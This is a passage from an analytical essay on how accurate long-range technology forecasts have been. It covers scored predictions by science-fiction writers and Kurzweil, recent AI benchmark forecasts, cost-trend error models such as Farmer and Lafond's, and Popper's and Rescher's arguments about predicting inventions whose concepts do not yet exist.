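In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would read documents and books on their phone screens, and that only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars. He wrongly expected cars to hover a foot or two above the ground. Karnofsky judged Asimov's record quite impressive, Clarke's fairly solid and Heinlein's bad, and considered the overall record fine. Arb's *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022) was less positive, concluding that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

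Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found a much worse record. Kurzweil got 4 predictions right out of 59, or 7 per cent. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 per cent in the part of his 1997 book *Visions* that Luu read, and the business writer Patrick Dixon scored 10 per cent. Several others made predictions too vague to score. Luu found better forecasters only outside the list, among people he remembered as accurate, most of them in the software industry. He warns that choosing them from memory could bias the comparison.

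Luu rejects Karnofsky's verdict and accuses him of repeatedly "rounding up" in favour of the conclusion he wanted. He argues, among other things, that near misses should count as misses. The table shows that this makes a difference, but not enough to close the gap. For the three writers together, Karnofsky's method gives 44 per cent, and counting every doubtful case as a failure gives 37 per cent. Luu would exclude the truly ambiguous cases, so his figure would fall between the two.

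The more important complaint is about what Arb counted as right. One "unambiguously right" item was a string of questions about whether computers would make sport less interesting, which could hardly have turned out false. Other items Arb counted as right said that something "may well" happen or that an existing trend would grow somewhat. Luu does not score such statements and marks the rest exactly as written. In *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*, Spicer describes a small independent check in which a language model rescored one of Asimov's newspaper articles. The model agreed with Arb on seven of ten matched predictions, and its scores were generally harsher. Spicer had adjusted the instructions to bring the model closer to Arb, so the disagreement may have been larger before that.

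Luu's essay provides a rough measure of how much strict scoring matters. Nine predictions that the programmer Steve Yegge made in 2004 scored 4.5 points when Luu read them as written, and would have scored 7 or 8 with credit for being broadly right. Strict reading therefore lowered Yegge's score by about 40 per cent. The same discount would lower the three writers' combined 44 per cent to between 25 and 28. On this estimate, which rests on nine predictions by one person, scoring rules explain roughly half of the gap between the writers and Kurzweil.

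Deadlines probably explain some of the remaining difference. Most of the writers' predictions had no clear date, so Arb filled in a typical one for each author, usually several decades away. Kurzweil often named a particular year or decade, and was marked wrong if the technology came later.

Easy predictions do not seem to have inflated Asimov's and Clarke's success rates. Arb rated difficulty from 1, for things already generally known, to 5. On predictions rated 4 or 5, Asimov got 10 right and 11 wrong and Clarke got 14 right and 10 wrong, slightly better than their overall rates. Heinlein got 1 right and 16 wrong. Hindsight may have influenced the ratings, however, because Arb's label for level 5 begins with "prescient", a word nobody would naturally apply to a failed prediction. By contrast, Luu argues that Kurzweil's few successes were mostly safe predictions, such as that no giant economic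 collapse would stop growth. On that evidence, Kurzweil does not deserve extra credit for boldness, because his bold predictions failed.

Luu concedes that the three writers still score significantly higher than the futurists when near misses count as failures. This remaining difference is in the people and their methods. Kurzweil, for example, expected exponential or even faster progress in almost everything. Neither sample represents forecasters in general, because Karnofsky picked three famous authors and Luu picked people whom Wikipedia's editors regarded as notable futurists.

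Kurzweil's record makes a useful test because both sides discuss it:

| Predictions | What counted as right | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 147 made since the 1990s | A supporter's tally, including 12 that were off by a year or two | 86% |
| 59 from the list that this supporter cited | Luu's strict reading | 7% |
| Made in 1999 about 2009 | True or weakly true, leaving out undecided cases | About 50% |
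| Made in 1999 about 2019 | True or weakly true, leaving out undecided cases | Just over 25% |
| Made in 1999 about 2019 | Share of individual ratings that were "true" | 12% |
| Made in 1999 about 2019 | Average rating rounds to "true" | 3% |

The last three rows describe the same 105 predictions, which Stuart Armstrong, co-author of the study of intergalactic probes, asked volunteers to rate. Luu prefers the 3 per cent, which comes from averaging the ratings for each prediction, because volunteers could skip questions and this makes a total of all their ratings hard to interpret. But averaging moves nearly every prediction towards the middle. If four people call a prediction true and one calls it false, the average is only "weakly true". Averaging also reduces the failures, from 52 per cent of ratings to about 30 per cent of predictions. The 3 per cent is therefore probably too harsh. Even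 in the more favourable count of all ratings, though, Kurzweil's failures for 2019 outnumbered his successes by almost three to one.

Karnofsky and Luu disagree about what these scores imply for AI. Karnofsky accepts that past forecasters were overconfident, but thinks they could still make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right. He argues that if casual remarks by novelists came true nearly half the time, then careful work on AI, with surveys, explicit probabilities and thousands of hours of research, deserves to be taken seriously. Luu answers that probabilities help only when they come from real knowledge of the subject. In one report that Karnofsky relied on, the chance of transformative AI ranged from 34 to 88 per cent depending on how much cheaper computing became, and the main estimate of that improvement came from someone without deep expertise in chips.

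Karnofsky's modest conclusion still holds under the stricter scoring, because a forecast of enormous change would be worth taking seriously even if it had only a one-in-four chance of being right. But a record like this doesn't justify confidence in any particular forecast, and Luu is right that adding a number to a guess does not make it more reliable.

### Recent forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts of AI from the 1960s, such as Good's and Clarke's, were too early, but many recent ones have erred in the other direction.

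In a 2022 tournament, participants forecast how well AI would do by June 2025 on three tests, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports that specialists gave probabilities of 21, 25 and 44 per cent to the results AI actually achieved. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, underestimated progress even more. The institute also asked biosecurity experts when AI would cross a certain threshold of dangerous ability, and most said not until 2030, but AI had already crossed it in early 2025.

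Forecasts for a single year have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers in a survey with the scores at the end of the year:

| Test | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |

The first result is impressive because the best score had been 2 per cent until a new model raised it to 24. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the same group underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. The group was therefore more accurate about the technical measures than about what people would do with the technology or think of it.

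The evidence from 2026 again suggests that progress has been faster than expected. METR found a speed-up at Anthropic that exceeded Greenblatt's forecast. ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, provides another example. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median forecast for when AI would win was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the two were probably level. AI has not yet clearly won, so none of these forecasts has been proved wrong, but the later ones look too slow.

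The direction of past errors in AI forecasts is a poor guide to future ones because it has already changed once, so the recent errors don't justify moving every AI forecast earlier. Someone who had corrected for the excessive optimism of the 1960s would have made the recent errors worse. The recent forecasts also looked only one to eight years ahead, and most were about when a score on an existing test would rise. They are weak evidence about the accuracy of the surveys that put human-level AI in the 2040s, and weaker evidence about what would come after it.

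### The technologies that nobody listed

All these success rates start from a list of predictions and count how many came true. They omit the technologies that appeared without being on the list. A separate measure would be needed for those:

- Precision is the number of correct forecasts divided by the number of forecasts.
- Recall is the number of important technologies that someone forecast divided by the number that appeared.

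A forecaster who makes five predictions and gets four right has a precision of 80 per cent. If 20 important technologies appeared in that time, the forecaster's recall is 20 per cent, because the predictions covered four of the 20. Every rate in the technology studies above measures precision. Kott and Perconti say that not counting the technologies forecasters missed is perhaps the most profound limitation of their work, since failing to foresee a weapon can harm an army as much as expecting one that never arrives.

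A Scientific American review of Asimov's predictions lists the internet as a major development that even Asimov missed. But recall is also hard to measure. The 1964 forecast of a central data store with wide access resembles the internet in some ways, so a generous scorer could count it, though a strict one would object that the internet has no centre.

The existing records are therefore most useful for judging successors that people have already described, such as molecular nanotechnology or emulated brains. They suggest that a non-obvious proposal has perhaps an even chance of arriving within a few decades, or a much lower chance if forecasts are scored strictly, and that any predicted date is probably wrong. These odds may still be too high, because many of the successful predictions were about computing and few of the predictions were as ambitious as nanotechnology.

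If nobody has described AGI's successor, there is no prediction to score. A researcher could still estimate how often forecasters miss important technologies by asking historians to list the most important ones of 2020, without looking at old forecasts, and then searching forecasts made in 1990 for each one. None of these studies did that, so even a precision of 76 per cent does not show how likely it is that AGI's successor is missing from every current list.

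## Why do long-range forecasts fail, and how fast do errors grow?

Forecasts made decades ahead have a mixed record, partly because of poor judgement. But even a careful forecaster with good data would make errors, and these grow as the forecast extends further ahead. This growth is easiest to measure in the most favourable case, where the technology already exists and its cost has fallen steadily for years. Forecasts of AGI's successor will probably be less accurate, since it may not exist yet and has no past costs to extrapolate from.

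### A known technology on a steady trend

Many technologies get cheaper by roughly the same percentage each year. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, turned this pattern into a model that also estimates how wrong its own forecasts will be:

next year's y = this year's y + μ + n

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, so equal percentage changes in cost are equal changes in y. The drift μ is the average yearly change in y, about −0.10 for a technology that gets 10 per cent cheaper a year. The shock n is a random number with mean zero and standard deviation K, so K measures how noisy the trend is. Such a path is a random walk with drift, and its shocks are permanent. If a shortage raises the price of solar panels by 15 per cent one year, the next year's fall starts from the higher price, and the price has no tendency to return to its old trend line.

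A forecaster who doesn't know μ can estimate it by averaging the past m yearly changes, then extend the line t years ahead. The result will be wrong for two reasons:

- **Future shocks.** Each shock has a variance of K². The variances of independent shocks add up, so t years of them contribute K²t.
- **A misjudged trend.** The average of m past changes has a variance of K²/m. The forecaster applies the same wrong trend every year, which multiplies the error by t and its variance by t². The contribution is K²t²/m.

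Past and future shocks are independent, so the variance of the whole error is

K²(t + t²/m)

Suppose K is 0.15, which is about right for solar panels, and the forecaster has data on 20 past changes. Ten years ahead, the standard deviation is 0.15 × √(10 + 100/20) = 0.58. Since y is a logarithm, this is a factor of e^0.58, or about 1.8. About one time in three, the true cost would be more than 1.8 times the forecast or less than the forecast divided by 1.8. The same calculation gives a typical error of a factor of 1.2 after one year and 7 after fifty.

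Up to 20 years ahead, most of the variance comes from future shocks. Beyond that, error in the estimated trend matters more, and at 50 years it accounts for 71 per cent of the variance. A longer record would reduce only the trend error. Even if the true trend were known, a 50-year forecast would still typically miss by a factor of 2.9.

Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies, including transistors, polyester and beer. They made 6,391 forecasts from past dates, each using the previous six years of data to predict costs up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice as large as predicted. Shocks were correlated, so one year of slow progress made another more likely. The model fit best when they assumed that 63 per cent of each year's shock carries over into the next year's change. The table applies this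 to the solar example, with costs falling 10 per cent a year.

| Years ahead | Typical error, independent shocks | Typical error, correlated shocks | Chance that the cost is higher than today, correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Factor of 1.2 | Factor of 1.2 | 26% |
| 10 | Factor of 1.8 | Factor of 2.2 | 10% |
| 50 | Factor of 7 | Factor of 15 | 3% |

Forecasting further ahead makes it harder to predict how much a technology's cost will fall but easier to predict that it will fall, because a steady decline adds up faster than the errors do. After 50 years, the central forecast is a cost about 150 times lower than today's, with a typical error range of 10 to 2,200 times lower. That range is too wide for planning a budget, but it supports the claim that the technology will become much cheaper.

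Even these figures are probably too favourable. The test stopped at 20 years, so the 50-year row is an extrapolation. Farmer and Lafond also started with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 whose costs did not fall significantly over the whole record, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. A forecaster at the start of those records could not have known which technologies to drop.

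Technologies that improved faster were also noisier. DNA sequencing, the fastest in the collection, had a K of 0.83 and a record of only 12 yearly changes. With those values, a ten-year forecast would typically be off by a factor of 35, even if the shocks were independent. AI may resemble DNA sequencing more than solar panels, since effective compute grows several-fold a year and some AI records are only a decade long.

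### When the trend changes

The model treats the true trend as fixed. Farmer and Lafond's data contain several clear breaks, where a technology's rate of progress changed, but these were too few and too small to ruin forecasts within 20 years. Small changes can add more error over longer periods. Suppose the true rate typically shifts by one percentage point from one year to the next. In the solar example with independent shocks, this raises the typical error after ten years from a factor of 1.8 to only 1.9, a difference that could easily be missed in a test. After 50 years, it raises the typical error from a factor of 7 to a factor of 23.

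A forecaster can sometimes anticipate a break in a cost trend by splitting the cost into parts, as Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) did for wind and solar power in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* Wind turbines have become about 4 per cent cheaper a year since 1980. The other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, have not fallen, perhaps because larger turbines are harder to put up. As turbines get cheaper, these other costs make up more of the total, which must therefore fall more slowly. Baumgärtner and Farmer expect wind power to cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and eventually to level off near $35. For solar power, both parts have fallen by about 12 per cent a year, and they expect a cost of $8 per megawatt-hour by 2050. The $35 level for wind is itself a forecast, since it assumes that nobody will find a cheaper way to install turbines.

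Performance can also improve in jumps. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, studied 1.74 million catalogue records of electronic components. They counted a substantial advance whenever the best products on some measure improved by more than about 26 per cent between one observation and the next. On the 29 measures they examined in detail, 78 per cent of such episodes lasted a single year. When they tried to predict advances on 204 measures, adding twenty indicators of product mix and competition between manufacturers did not improve on forecasts from the history of the best products alone. A smooth curve through data like these could be wrong about most individual years even if it were right about the average over decades.

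### Forecasting from production instead of time

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the cost of making aeroplanes fell by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubled. This pattern, now called Wright's law, has the formula

cost = a × (cumulative production)^(−b)

where a and b are constants for each technology. For solar panels b is about 0.38. Doubling the number of panels ever made multiplies the cost by 2^(−0.38), or 0.77, a fall of 23 per cent.

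Wright's law predicts a technology's cost from how much of it has been produced, on the reasoning that manufacturers learn by making things. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) tested it on 51 technologies and found its forecasts only slightly better than those based on time alone. The test also gave Wright's law an advantage by using the true figures for later production, which a real forecaster would not have.

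The two methods perform alike because production usually grows exponentially. If cumulative production doubles every two years, a 23 per cent fall in cost per doubling is the same as a fall of about 12 per cent a year. Their forecasts differ only when production's growth rate changes. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that, at current growth rates, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so growth has to slow before then. With slower growth, Wright's law gives a cost for solar power in 2050 of $12 to $15 rather than $8.

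Governments care which law is right because, if production causes costs to fall, they can make a technology cheaper by buying more of it. But falling costs can also cause production to rise, since people buy more of something when it gets cheaper. Wartime orders help separate the two effects because armies bought weapons because they needed them, not because prices had dropped. Baumgärtner and Farmer cite a study of the Second World War indicating that extra demand lowered costs, although a simple time trend predicted costs about as well.

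With a young technology, the forecaster also has to decide whose production counts. Electrolysers, machines that split water into hydrogen and oxygen, come in several designs, and manufacturers in one country may or may not learn from those in another. Atouife and Jenkins (2026), in *The structure of technological learning*, found that plausible assumptions about this shared learning lead to widely different cost paths. Where there has been no production, neither law gives a forecast. The number of past changes, m, is zero, and the error formula divides by m.

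### What a cost curve leaves out

Most candidates for AGI's successor have no past costs for forecasters to extrapolate. Nobody has built a molecular assembler or emulated a human brain, for example. Every technology in Farmer and Lafond's collection had already succeeded well enough for someone to record its price. A forecaster in 1930 would have had to foresee that transistors and DNA sequencing would exist before predicting their costs.

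Technologies also affect one another. A solar panel is worth more if batteries are cheap, because people want electricity at night, but the standard measure of solar power's cost leaves this out. When Farmer and Lafond calculate the chance that solar panels will undercut a rival, they assume the two costs move independently. But one discovery could lower both costs, or one technology could take the customers the other needs to improve.

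Forecasters can overestimate demand for a technology that works. In 1970 the American telephone company AT&T began offering Picturephone, a video telephone service, in Pittsburgh, and hardly anyone subscribed. Video calls became common decades later, when people already owned computers and phones with cameras. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) reports the opposite error for renewable energy, which spread faster than most energy models predicted.

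People also react to forecasts. Chip makers planned their research to keep up with Moore's law, which helped it come true. *Making AI Inevitable* describes a similar pressure in AI, where people who believe it will transform society want to build it first. Warnings can have the opposite effect. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, after several hacking incidents involving AI agents, Anthropic's chief executive called for a voluntary slowdown, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call. If companies did slow down, a forecast of rapid and dangerous progress could turn out wrong because people had believed it.

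### Errors of judgement

The National Academies' *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies* notes that extrapolation becomes unreliable when the forces behind a trend change, but people are tempted to extend trends without asking what caused them. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. At that rate, people's remaining years would increase as they aged. The actual rise was about 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and by 2016 Kurzweil had moved his ten-year prediction to 2029. Much of the worldwide rise came from poorer countries catching up as fewer people died young. Saving a child from an infection can add 70 years of life, but once a country saves nearly all its children, further gains depend on keeping old people alive longer,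 which is much harder.

Some forecasters apply one idea to everything. In the early twentieth century the American historian Henry Adams noticed that coal output kept doubling, derived a law of acceleration from this, and eventually applied it to human thought. *Making AI Inevitable* recounts that Adams expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The opposite idea, that all growth levels off in an S-curve, can also mislead. Theodore Modis, a prominent critic of Kurzweil, fitted such a curve to early internet use and estimated in 2005 that use would level off at about 72 per cent. Internet use in the United States is now about 92 per cent. Modis had rightly called his estimate notional, because the early part of an S-curve looks much the same wherever the top is.

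Other errors come from declaring something impossible. In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), Arthur C. Clarke blamed these on failures of nerve and failures of imagination. In a failure of nerve, the forecaster has all the relevant facts but will not accept what follows from them. In 1926 the chemist A. W. Bickerton argued that no rocket could reach the Moon, because nitroglycerine contains only about a tenth of the energy needed to lift its own weight away from the Earth. But a rocket burns most of its fuel early, so it does not have to carry it all the way, and other fuels release more energy than nitroglycerine. Tsiolkovsky had published the correct calculation in 1903.

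A failure of imagination happens when the decisive fact is still undiscovered and the forecaster does not allow for that. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that people would never find out what the stars are made of. About 25 years later, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed that each chemical element produces its own pattern of lines in light, which let astronomers identify the elements in the Sun. Unlike Bickerton, Comte could not have found his mistake by checking the physics of his day.

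Hope may also influence the dates that people choose. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would copy their minds into computers. The predicted dates matched the years in which the predictors would turn 70. This anecdotal evidence gave rise to the Maes–Garreau law, which holds that most favourable predictions about future technology fall just within the predictor's lifetime. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested a strict version of the law, in which the date falls right at the end of the predictor's expected life, against 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. Many of the dates were well before or well after that point. A looser version, in which the date falls anywhere within the predictor's lifetime, would be a poor test of bias, since a 30-year-old could meet it with any date in the next 40 years. Armstrong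 and Sotala also found that more than a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years away, whenever people had made them.

Consulting several experts can reduce individual bias, but in a group, a forceful member may sway the others, and the wish to agree can keep people from voicing doubts. The RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s and 1960s to avoid these problems. Experts answer separately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then revise their own answers. Critics object that seeking consensus can discard a minority view worth keeping.

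Whole professions can also be wrong in the same direction for a long time. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. For solar power, experts' cost forecasts were too high. Baumgärtner and Farmer compared their own forecasts with about 570 projections from 13 models that climate researchers use, and found that 85 per cent of the solar projections were higher than the median of their own forecasts. Much of the gap arose because many projections started from an outdated figure for what solar power already cost. After a correction for this, most of them agreed well with the new forecasts.

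### Why feedback in AI research widens the range

In Farmer and Lafond's model, a lucky year leaves a technology permanently ahead but has no lasting effect on how fast it improves. If AI speeds up AI research, being ahead also means improving faster. The growth model of recursive improvement, in which f measures feedback, shows how much this could matter. Suppose one AI project starts 10 per cent ahead of another and they are otherwise identical:

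| Feedback | Lead after 2 years | Lead after 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| f = −0.5 | 6% | 5% |
| f = 0 | 10% | 10% |
| f = 0.5 | 40% | 154% |

A shock has the same effect as a head start, so with positive feedback, a chance discovery or a late delivery of chips could make a large difference a few years later. On an ordinary trend, the effect would stay the same size.

Not knowing the strength of the feedback widens the range much further. METR's central estimate was that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Over five years, a constant speed-up of 1.1 would produce 5.5 years of progress at the old pace, and one of 2.9 would produce 14.5. One year of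 data fits both a constant speed-up and one that doubles every year. If the speed-up were 2 in the first year and doubled every year after that, the five-year total would be 62 years of progress.

Outsiders may also notice a change late. As thezvi observes, someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could have argued that there had been one jump and no lasting change of pace. Results from unreleased models made that argument much harder to defend.

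More data would help, but the shape of the curve is hard to identify even with several years of data. In April Epoch AI fitted eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola, to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each predicted later results, mainly over the following six months. On three of the measures, a pair of straight lines did best, one for reasoning models and a flatter one for the rest. But several curves that keep getting steeper also did well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. On the fourth measure, where models get only five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line fitted best. The formula K²(t + t²/m) assumes a particular shape for the trend, so it does not include the error from choosing the wrong curve.

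One objection is that feedback is not new. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, yet chips improved at a fairly steady rate, apparently because the work got harder about as fast as the tools got better. If AI research follows the same pattern, past trends could be a fair guide to the spread of outcomes. People also still limit the feedback loop. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's judgement that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training a model.

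That is a good reason to give steady progress a substantial probability, but a forecaster would need much stronger evidence to leave out the alternatives. The possible errors are also lopsided, because a stall would leave AI near its present level, whereas a few years of strong feedback could take it far beyond the old trend. A forecast that advanced AI will produce nanotechnology by a certain date is subject to all of this uncertainty, as well as the uncertainty about nanotechnology itself.

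## Can an invention be predicted before its concepts exist?

The error formulas for cost curves apply to technologies that already have a name and a price, and AGI's successor may have neither. An invention is conceptually novel if nobody could have described it with the concepts available before it. An engineer in 1800 could have followed a description of a diesel engine, but a description of a nuclear reactor would have made no sense, because nobody knew that atoms have nuclei. Several philosophers have argued that forecasters cannot foresee conceptually novel inventions, and that better data would not help because the obstacle is logical.

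### Popper's argument

The best-known version is by the philosopher Karl Popper, in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). By historicism Popper meant theories that claim to predict the future of society from laws of history, as Marxism does. The preface, quoted by naimisha_forest, in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, argues in five steps:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of human history.
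2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Nobody can therefore predict the future course of human history.
4. There can therefore be no theory of history that supports predictions as theoretical physics does.
5. Historicism therefore fails, because such a theory is what it aims for.

The argument depends almost entirely on step 2. Popper defended it by saying that people can't know today what they will only find out tomorrow. If someone in 1957 had known how the internet would work, that knowledge would already have existed in 1957. Popper admitted that this was not a proof, and published one in *The Open Universe* (1982). It concerns a predictor, human or machine, that tries to calculate its own future results. To predict on Monday which mathematical proof it will find on Friday, a machine has to work out the proof on Monday, which leaves nothing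 to predict. Popper thought the same held for a whole society of predictors. If a faster machine in the society found the proof on Tuesday, the society would already know it on Tuesday and would not be predicting it.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that step 2 is true only by definition, because Popper counts something as future knowledge only if nobody has it yet. A teacher who tells a class, "You can't know the answers to questions you don't know the answers to," is right, but has not shown that the exam contains any such questions. Similarly, Popper has not shown that any particular discovery is unpredictable. The critic still expects many surprises in the next century, but bases this on past experience.

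The objection succeeds against the short argument. The later proof does show that no society can know the full content of a discovery before making it, but it leaves open how much people can know about a discovery without knowing all of it.

Step 3 is also weaker than it sounds, because new knowledge affects some parts of history more than others. Popper accepted this. He meant his argument to exclude predictions only so far as the growth of knowledge could affect them, and he thought economists could still predict what would happen under stated conditions. *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) gives the example of Malthus, who predicted that population would outrun the food supply because he could not have known how much farming would improve. Marx supplied some of the new knowledge himself, since capitalists could read his account of capitalism's weaknesses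 and try to correct them.

McDonough concludes that Popper refuted Marx's claim to a science of history but not the theory of Oswald Spengler, who relied on an intuitive sense of how civilisations grow and decline. Spengler's predictions could still be unreliable even if Popper's argument does not apply to them. A 1959 review, *Historical Laws*, criticises Popper for constructing "historicism" selectively, which allowed him to link it to totalitarianism. This criticism concerns how Popper described his opponents, so the five steps of his argument could be sound even if the criticism is correct.

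Among the proposals for AGI's successor, Kurzweil's six epochs are closest to the kind of prediction Popper attacked, because they project a fixed series of stages from a supposed pattern in the past. Hanson's next growth mode is less open to Popper's criticism, since Hanson predicts a rate of growth without specifying the technology.

### The wheel

Alasdair MacIntyre made Popper's point with a story in *After Virtue* (1981). In the Old Stone Age, one person predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years, and another asks what a wheel is. The first describes a rim, spokes and a hub, then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just done it. MacIntyre concludes that the idea of predicting a radically new concept makes no sense. His argument covers only radically new concepts, so a person who already has carts can still predict a bigger one.

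MacIntyre's story is persuasive because describing a wheel is most of the work of inventing one. Other inventions, such as a pill that stops ageing, are easy to describe, and most of the work is in finding out how to make them. MacIntyre's forecaster could also have predicted, in words everyone understood, that people would find an easier way to move heavy loads. That prediction would have been correct, and relevant to people who carried loads for a living.

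### The questions of future science

In *The problem of future knowledge*, the philosopher Rescher (2012) accepts that people can sometimes predict that a discovery will be made, but holds that they can't predict what it will be. He adds that they can't even formulate the questions that future scientists will ask. Scientists in antiquity, for example, could not have asked about the half-life of californium, or understood it if someone had told them.

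Two lists of mathematical problems give a rough test of this claim. In 1900 David Hilbert presented 23 problems for the coming century, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven. Only the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is on both lists. At least four of the other six Clay problems, including P versus NP, rely on concepts that nobody had in 1900. Rescher is therefore mostly right about questions, at least over a century, though the exception is one of the most important problems in mathematics.

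Hilbert's tenth problem shows that people can ask a question long before they have the concepts needed to answer it. In 1900 Hilbert asked for a method of deciding whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no such method exists. Nobody could have proved this in 1900, because the proof required an exact definition of "method", which Turing and others worked out in the 1930s.

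Rescher also describes a trade-off between detail and security. Someone who looks at a tree may estimate its height at about 25 feet, be quite sure that it is between 20 and 30, and be completely certain that it is between an inch and 100 yards. Similarly, in forecasts of science, "something will eventually replace AGI as the leading technology" is fairly safe but nearly useless, while a forecast of molecular assemblers by 2035 is useful but much less safe. Rescher thinks the trade-off is worst for the most important discoveries, because being unexpected is part of what makes a discovery important.

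A similar difficulty is that nobody knows how much science has left to discover, whereas geologists can estimate undiscovered oil because they know how large the Earth is. Rescher warns that people with modest wishes or little imagination could believe they had complete control over nature because they could do everything they thought of doing. This makes technological maturity hard to recognise, because a civilisation that lacked the concepts for the remaining capabilities could not notice that they were missing.

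### Possibilities that nobody can list

Physicists can often list everything a system might do, even when they can't predict what it will do. A coin can land in two ways, and a gas can be in any combination of the positions and speeds of its molecules. Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012), in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, argue that nobody can make such a list for evolution. One of their examples is the swim bladder, a gas-filled organ that lets a fish hover at a chosen depth. It probably evolved from the lungs of early fish, but nobody listing the functions of those lungs beforehand would have had a reason to include hovering. Swim bladders then created another new possibility, because bacteria or worms could evolve to live in them.

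Kauffman extends the argument to technology. A screwdriver can turn screws, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. No rule can generate all its uses, because they depend on what else is around and what people want.

Forecasters seem unable to assign a probability to each possible successor of AGI and expect the total to cover everything, even if physics allows only a finite number of possible states. The Bekenstein bound implies that a region with limited energy has finitely many distinguishable states, so a full list of them would include every possible screwdriver, door and fish. Kauffman could answer that a list of arrangements of atoms includes no information about which ones are useful, or for what, and that seems right.

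They may still be able to estimate how often something new will turn up. I. J. Good, of the "last invention" argument, published a method for this in 1953 that he credited to Alan Turing:

chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ n₁/N

Here N is the number of observations so far and n₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. Suppose a naturalist has caught 1,000 butterflies, and 40 species appear only once. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 40 in 1,000, or 4 per cent. This is because a butterfly picked at random from the collection has exactly a 4 per cent chance of being the only one of its species, and the next catch should be much like a random pick. The formula does not predict what the new species will look like.

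Tria, Loreto and colleagues (2014), in *The dynamics of correlated novelties*, built a model in which one novelty leads to others, as Kauffman describes. Someone draws a coloured ball from an urn, then returns it with ρ more balls of the same colour. If the colour has never come up before, ν + 1 balls in entirely new colours go in as well. When ν is smaller than ρ, the number of different colours drawn grows roughly as

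(number of draws)^(ν/ρ)

With ν = 1 and ρ = 2, a hundred times as many draws produce only about ten times as many colours. Similar curves fit the appearance of new words in books and of new songs in people's listening records.

Both methods rely on people continuing to search in the same way, which AGI might change. They also count all novelties equally, so a new kind of paperclip counts as much as the transistor. But they show that a set of possibilities can have predictable statistics even if no one can list them.

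### What can still be predicted

A forecast need not describe how an invention works, so the economics writer Samuel Brittan, quoted by Routledge, went too far in thinking that Popper's book "puts paid to all attempts at futurology". In the table, an imaginary expert in 1900 is asked about four later inventions.

| Invention | Could the expert have described its purpose? | Could the expert have described how it works? |
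|---|---|---|
| Communications satellite | Yes | Yes, from Newton's laws and what was known about radio |
| RSA encryption, which lets strangers exchange secret messages | Yes | Yes, since it uses eighteenth-century number theory |
| MRI scanner | Yes, as a way to see inside the body | No, because nobody knew of atomic nuclei |
| Quantum error correction | No | No |

Only the last invention is completely unpredictable. Without any idea of how an MRI scanner would work, the expert could have predicted that doctors would one day get detailed pictures of soft tissue. According to Mises Wire, some people did predict television early in the twentieth century without knowing how to build it.

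Atomic weapons are an even clearer case. Rescher argues that experts forecast science badly and cites as evidence the Nobel laureate Robert Millikan, who thought it highly improbable that the atom held much usable energy. But Millikan was responding to the chemist Frederick Soddy, who had speculated that it did. The novelist H. G. Wells read Soddy and in 1914 published a story about "atomic bombs" that destroy cities. Wells was right about the weapon's purpose and political importance but wrong about how it would work. His bombs go on exploding for weeks because he knew about radioactive decay but not chain reactions, which Leo Szilard conceived in 1933.

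Predicting that a need will be met can fail too. Alchemists tried for centuries to make cheap gold, and nobody can do it yet. People will keep looking for a way to meet a strong need, but judging whether one exists takes some knowledge of physics.

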